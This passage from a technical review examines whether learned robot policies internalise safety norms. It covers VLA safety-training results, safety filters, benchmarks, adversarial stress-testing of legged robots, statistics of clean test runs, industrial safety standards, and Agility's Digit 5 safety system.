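| TurtleBot, SafeVLA | 34% / 14.6 | 29% / 22.6 | 30% / 22.7 | 30% / 22.7 |
| TurtleBot, ShieldVLA | 54% / 6.9 | 51% / 7.8 | 59% / 5.7 | 51% / 10.7 |
| Find, SafeVLA | 59% / 1.8 | 54% / 3.4 | 59% / 2.3 | 56% / 3.3 |
| Find, ShieldVLA | 68% / 1.4 | 70% / 1.2 | 64% / 0.9 | 70% / 0.8 |
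| Fetch, SafeVLA | 34% / 9.0 | 31% / 15.1 | 32% / 8.3 | 30% / 12.7 |
| Fetch, ShieldVLA | 49% / 5.5 | 45% / 6.2 | 45% / 6.3 | 45% / 7.2 |

Each cell gives success, then average cost. On the TurtleBot task, cost is the number of control steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. A VLA without safety training had a cost of 22.2 on this task under ordinary conditions. SafeVLA's cost was slightly higher than that when the colours or lighting were new, so its safety advantage apparently depended on how the scene looked. ShieldVLA kept most of its advantage on all three tasks, although its TurtleBot cost rose by about half when colour and lighting changed together.

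This is one of the more direct tests of internalisation in a VLA, because no filter was running and the weights were fixed. The robot still avoided obstacles in colours it had not seen before, which partly answers the question about grey cylinders and red boxes. Tayal and Nambi did not add harmless objects in the old obstacle colour or change the obstacles' shapes, so the policy might still rely on another cue that accompanied the hazard in training.

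The paper's explanation of the result is less convincing. It suggests that the safety estimate becomes more cautious when the scene looks unfamiliar and steers the policy away from danger sooner. But the estimate affects only training updates, and the robot runs without it afterwards, so whatever kept the robot safe in new colours must have been in the policy's weights.

The paper also describes the last column both as a joint change of colour and lighting and as an average over the separate variants. For ShieldVLA on the TurtleBot task, an average would lie between 5.7 and 7.8, so the reported 10.7 fits only the first description.

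Tayal and Nambi ran all their tests in simulation and trained the rival SafeVLA policies themselves. Every method started from the same pre-trained model, which supports attributing differences in the results to the later training. However, it is unclear whether the version without safety training had any reinforcement learning, because its 30 per cent success rate on the TurtleBot task matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for an imitation-trained policy. The experiment can therefore compare two ways of training for safety, but it cannot separate the effect of the safety cost from that of reinforcement learning.

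### Seeing an obstacle and avoiding it

A VLA may contain useful information about its surroundings without acting on it. VLAs process images with many attention heads, each of which assigns weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next calculation. Park and colleagues looked for heads that reveal which object the robot is about to approach. They ran π0.5 on four simulated tasks, measured how much of each head's weight fell on the target object, and selected the head with the highest share.

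This head locates the target rather than the hazard. The researchers' program treats every other object as an obstacle and passes its position to a safety filter based on a control barrier function. A separate image model, which they trained for this purpose, finds and tracks the objects. The title *Your Model Already Knows* therefore overstates the result, because much of the information about obstacles came from outside the VLA.

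The filter greatly reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO, to which Park and colleagues added a third level with moving obstacles. Across the four groups of tasks and three levels, π0.5 hit an obstacle in 48.5 to 95 per cent of episodes without the filter and in 6.5 to 45.5 per cent with it. When obstacles moved, a filter that recorded their positions only at the start helped little on most groups of tasks, with collisions in 50 to 90.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 14 to 34 per cent for the filter that kept updating.

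A norm has to affect what the robot does. If a policy encodes the position of a glass but would move its arm along the same path if the glass weren't there, that information doesn't protect the glass. The filter used what the policy encoded to steer the robot away from collisions that the policy still proposed. The result may be useful to engineers, since training could perhaps teach a policy to use what it already encodes, but it isn't evidence that the policy had internalised a limit.

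### What imitation and pre-training contribute

Park and colleagues' unfiltered results also suggest how much the demonstrations matter. On average, π0.5 completed 55.0 per cent of the Level I tasks, but only 11.5 per cent safely. *SafeDojo*'s imitation-trained model completed 52.1 per cent, but 39.0 per cent safely. It had learned from collision-free demonstrations with the obstacles present, whereas π0.5 apparently faced familiar scenes with obstacles added. The 27.5-point gap in safe success is almost twice the 14.3 points that SafeDojo's reinforcement learning later added. The two models differ in design, and the studies may not count collisions in the same way, so this is only weak evidence that careful demonstrations can improve safety as much as training with a safety cost.

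There is even less evidence about pre-training. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of SPOC with different pre-trained image networks and no reinforcement learning. On the fetching task, three versions had nearly the same success rate, 13.5 or 14 per cent, but their average costs were 14.0, 32.4 and 41.4. The version with the lowest cost on fetching had the highest of the three on the picking-up task. The choice of image network may well affect how often a VLA causes damage, but these figures are not evidence that pre-training taught any of the three to avoid damage across tasks.

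## How are these claims tested, and what can the tests show?

Experimenters usually test a robot's safety by running it many times and averaging its penalties for unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, let laboratories compare those averages. A low average is weak evidence that a robot has internalised a norm, so some researchers also shift the hazards slightly or train a second program to make the robot fail.

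### What benchmarks score

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and later benchmarks followed its pattern. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, whose positions changed with each episode. They were scored on average return and average cost per episode, and on average cost per step over all of training. Safety-Gymnasium extended these tasks in 2023 and added runners with speed limits, including HalfCheetah. Newer benchmarks for vision-language-action models also record the kind of damage a robot does.

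The cost over training measures how much harm a robot does while it learns. A filter that blocked every unsafe action would reduce this score to zero, even if the policy had learned nothing about hazards.

The average cost after training is more relevant, but the test episodes normally come from the same generator as the training episodes. If the generator makes only grey pillars, success in 1,000 new arrangements shows that the policy hasn't memorised the pillars' positions, but not whether it would avoid an obstacle of another colour.

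Experimenters would learn more by testing the same policy with the filter on and off, in both familiar and changed conditions. Few studies report all four results, and the one most often missing is for changed conditions with the filter off.

A robot can also do more damage simply because it attempts more, as in SafeVLA's fetching task. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated UR5 arm to grasp a cube, with and without safety penalties. The arm trained with penalties committed fewer violations overall, but it hit the cube and broke the speed limit more often. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this arm touched the cube more because it made more successful attempts. Violations per episode can't test that explanation, but counting them per attempt would help.

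### Moving the edge of the hazard

A boundary test moves a hazard slightly and records whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. Suppose a robot normally passes a pillar with 0.69 metres of clearance, and engineers make the pillar 10 centimetres wider on that side. A policy that responds to the gap moves its path out by 10 centimetres and keeps its clearance, while one that has learned a fixed path now passes at 0.59 metres. Neither policy causes a collision, so counting collisions would not reveal the difference.

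In *GUARDIAN*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. Their system pairs a reward-seeking learner with a safety filter called a guard. After training, they slightly shifted the boundaries of critical situations and measured how often the agent still chose correctly, a test they call margin scanning. They also replayed full episodes and counted the steps before the first violation. The agent trained with their guard was the most accurate in margin scanning. Its median time to first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best of four alternatives.

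It is unclear whether the guard stayed on during these tests. A guard that enforced every rule would have prevented all violations, so either it was off or the tests included violations its rules did not cover. If it was off, the result is evidence of internalisation in a game, but if it was on, the result reflects the guard as much as the policy.

The time to first violation is easy to interpret, but a tenth of the runs could fail within seconds without changing the median. A robot acting 50 times a second would take a little over three minutes to complete 9,634 steps.

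During the first 20,000 steps of training, Cai and colleagues counted how many of the learner's proposed actions would have broken a rule if the guard had not corrected them. This method would suit expensive robots, because engineers could estimate how much a policy relies on its safety filter without switching the filter off. The estimate would probably be too low, because the filter keeps the robot out of dangerous states that an unfiltered policy might enter.

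### An opponent that looks for falls

Engineers often test a walking robot by pushing it in random directions, but a random push seldom arrives at the worst moment. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy to find that moment. While the robot stayed up, this opponent received at each step

−1 + c₁ × tilt + c₂ × shaking + c₃ × torque above the limit

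The −1 term encourages the opponent to end the run quickly by making the robot fail. The other terms reward progress towards a fall, because the opponent would rarely cause one by chance at the start of training. Without further restriction, the opponent learned to switch abruptly between its strongest attacks in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large network weights, which produced smoother and more realistic disturbances.

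The first experiment used a simple controller on a simulated ANYmal, which had to walk over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. A trained opponent could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each of two axes. Four standard tests used pushes of similar strength: a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions, and impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the trained opponent made it fall every time.

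People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled pushes and some of the steering commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed upright against them for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An opponent limited to five changes a second, without access to the joint readings, toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average.

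A much stronger controller, which had won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, also had weaknesses. In this test, the opponent could alter the speed commands by up to half a metre per second, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. The robot stayed upright under each kind of attack alone but fell under any two together.

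Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the real robot using only the commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. In both simulation and reality, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. The attack was plausible, because the robot's estimator had produced errors of almost 3 degrees during ordinary walking on a flat indoor floor.

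Engineers can also train a robot against its opponent. Shi and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the random disturbances in training with learned attacks. After this training, a new opponent could no longer topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed commands about as accurately as before.

An earlier experiment with the simple controller shows how narrow such a repair can be. The first opponent could push sideways in only one direction, and further training taught the robot to withstand those pushes. A new opponent that could push from both sides toppled it again, mainly by pushing in the direction the first opponent couldn't. The robot had evidently learned to resist the pushes it trained against rather than pushes in general.

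A failed attack doesn't prove that a robot is safe. Shi and colleagues rewarded an opponent for lowering a robot's task reward. The opponent made the robot follow commands badly but never made it fall, although other opponents could topple the same robot. An opponent also searches only among the disturbances its designers allow, so one that controls only pushes and commands cannot reveal that a policy ignores red boxes.

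### How many clean runs are enough?

The 1,000 harmless pushes are consistent with the opponent succeeding on every attempt. Those pushes were chosen at random, so they support a claim only about pushes chosen the same way, and the opponent chose its pushes differently.

For conditions that do match the test, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. If a robot fails with probability p on each independent run, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

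p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that passes 30 tests without an accident could therefore still have one on every tenth run.

When a robot sometimes fails, the result is a range with two ends. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range for k successes in n runs as

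(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. In the first real layout of Cinun and Hu's trials, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 runs and CBF-RL in 19. The intervals are about 56 to 86 per cent for SAFTER and 46 to 78 per cent for CBF-RL. A rough interval for the difference between them runs from 13 percentage points in CBF-RL's favour to 33 in SAFTER's, so the trials cannot rank the two methods. If the true success rates were 73 and 63 per cent, experimenters would need about 340 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

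The same problem affects smaller gains. Abbas and colleagues report that their safety penalties raised the real arm's success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points across two scenarios. They ran 20 tests on this arm. If that means 20 for each method in each scenario, the improvement is one extra successful grasp.

Testing a single trained policy also does not show how much the training method's results vary. A method could produce a safe policy from one random start and a dangerous one from another, and 1,000 test runs of the safe policy would not reveal this. Evidence for a claim about the method therefore depends on how many times the researchers repeated the training. In many of the robot studies, they repeated it five times or fewer. By the table's first row, if five training runs all produce safe policies, up to 45 per cent of further runs could still produce unsafe ones.

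### Collisions and timeouts

Many navigation studies report a success rate and treat every other outcome as failure. If one robot hits something in 20 of 100 runs and another runs out of time in 20 of 100, both have a success rate of 80%, but only the first has a safety problem.

Counting only collisions can make a robot that often runs out of time look safer than it is. Suppose one robot collides in 5 of 100 runs, runs out of time in 60 and reaches its goal in 35, while another collides in 8 and reaches its goal in 92. The first has fewer collisions, but it collides in 12.5 per cent of the runs that end before the time limit, compared with 8 per cent for the second. Some of the first robot's 60 unfinished runs might also have ended in a collision if the experimenters had allowed more time.

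Studies therefore need to give successes, collisions and timeouts separately, along with the time limit and the distance travelled.

### What a safety standard covers

Manufacturers face a different kind of test before they can sell a robot for factory work. Under standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, engineers identify hazards and guard against them with defined safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a monitored speed limit. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 set reliability grades for those functions. At performance level d in ISO 13849, for example, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average.

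These grades apply to the safety function. The program that plans the robot's ordinary movements does not need a grade, so a learned policy can run an industrial arm if other equipment controls the hazards. Abbas and colleagues list safety-rated controllers, relays, emergency stops and scanners as the usual equipment for this.

A learned network could in principle perform a safety function itself, but relying on it would be hard to justify from test runs alone. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous running, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such failures occur less than once per million hours. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, the fourth generation of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers including Amazon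 and Toyota. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 46 per million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day could complete 3 million hours in 300 days, but the hours would all count only if no software change made the earlier ones irrelevant.

For conventional electronics, engineers avoid such long tests by calculating reliability from the failure rates of components, the amount of duplication and the share of faults the system can detect. A neural network has no comparable list of components to calculate from. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says manufacturers should measure how and when their AI models fail, and keep monitoring them after delivery for new conditions and declining performance. Agility also contributes to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in functional safety that ISO and IEC are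 preparing.

Abbas and colleagues tried to train a policy to follow part of a safety standard, ISO 10218. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward when the arm exceeded the standard's reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second in a collision. A successful grasp earned at least 5, so it could outweigh the penalty. On the real arm, the policy trained without the safety penalties did better on collision force, which the researchers think may be due to errors in the simulator's physics. The program also ignored commands above the joint speed limit, so the tests could not show whether the policy would have kept to that limit by itself.

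They then estimated a probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a safety function fails when needed:

(1 − share of time in safe states) × (1 − average steps between failures)

As printed, this formula cannot give a probability when failures are more than one step apart. If the arm spent 99 per cent of its time in safe states and failed every 1,000 steps, the formula would give 0.01 × (1 − 1,000), or −9.99. The researchers may have rescaled the second term before using it. An industrial safety expert advised them on the assessment, but the formula does not support a safety rating for the policy.

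### Stopping a robot that can fall over

A separate safety function is harder to build for a humanoid than for an industrial arm. An arm can usually stop safely when its power is cut, but a standing humanoid may collapse onto someone. Agility encountered this problem with an early version of Digit that had its safety controller outside the robot. If communication between the two failed, the robot fell, which created a new hazard.

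Agility then gave the robot an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that its safety functions meet performance level d. Agility also added a stop that keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. Even so, Agility Robotics says every humanoid it had deployed worked behind physical barriers.

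During that kind of stop, a program must keep the robot balanced. If that program is a learned controller, the safety function still depends on a learned policy for a second or two, even if a completely separate computer orders the stop.

ISO 25785-1, a standard that Agility proposed, will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, published in September 2026, reports that a committee was still reviewing the text and that 89 member countries would then vote on it. Until the text is final, it remains open how the standard will treat learned balance and whether it will require a separate safety function. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

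### Is Digit's caution learned?

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and intends it to work near people without barriers. When someone approaches, the robot moves aside, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes this as cowering. An observer could easily take this behaviour for an internalised norm of keeping clear of people.

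The available evidence points to a separate safety system. According to Tangermann, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot has a "complex safe motion system" that chooses a response based on the kind of human presence it detects. Türkiye Gazetesi calls the sitting movement a programmed safety response and says the detection system includes an independent safety control unit. AI algorithms help detect the person, so part of the system is learned, but the decision to sit down apparently comes from a rule.

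Digit also has a learned whole-body controller, which Agility developed with NVIDIA's simulation software, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. It is unclear whether this controller carries out the sitting movement once the safety system triggers it.

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, which Agility is building into Digit 5, makes a similar division. In the version NVIDIA explains most fully, which monitors a warehouse through fixed cameras, a learned vision system detects people and vehicles and tracks their movements. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the vision system was trained on. Another program combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive late. The final decision to stop a robot or change its speed comes from a finite state machine, a set of written rules for moving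 between a fixed number of conditions. It runs on a part of the chip with its own power supply and clock, isolated from the processors that run the AI.

These rules can also relax protection. In one example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer, and its onboard safety system mistakes the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside and no worker is in the loading area, the state machine mutes the onboard system. It restores protection when someone enters or when the monitor reports degraded images. If the vision system missed a worker in a clear image, the onboard system would stay muted, so safety still depends on how well a learned detector finds people.

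NVIDIA reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined the forklift safety concept. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that checks how customers have integrated Halos, and an outside agency then decides on final certification. These checks cover the detection system, the rules and the electronics, but not how the robot's movement policy would behave around people without those safeguards.

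The policy's behaviour still affects the risk. Suppose a humanoid robot's policy brings it too close to someone once an hour, and the separate safety system fails to respond to one in 10,000 of these approaches. That leaves one unprotected approach every 10,000 hours on average. If the policy brought the robot too close only once in 100 hours, the interval would grow to a million hours. The gain would be smaller if the policy and the safety system tended to fail together, or if most close approaches happened because people walked up to the robot.
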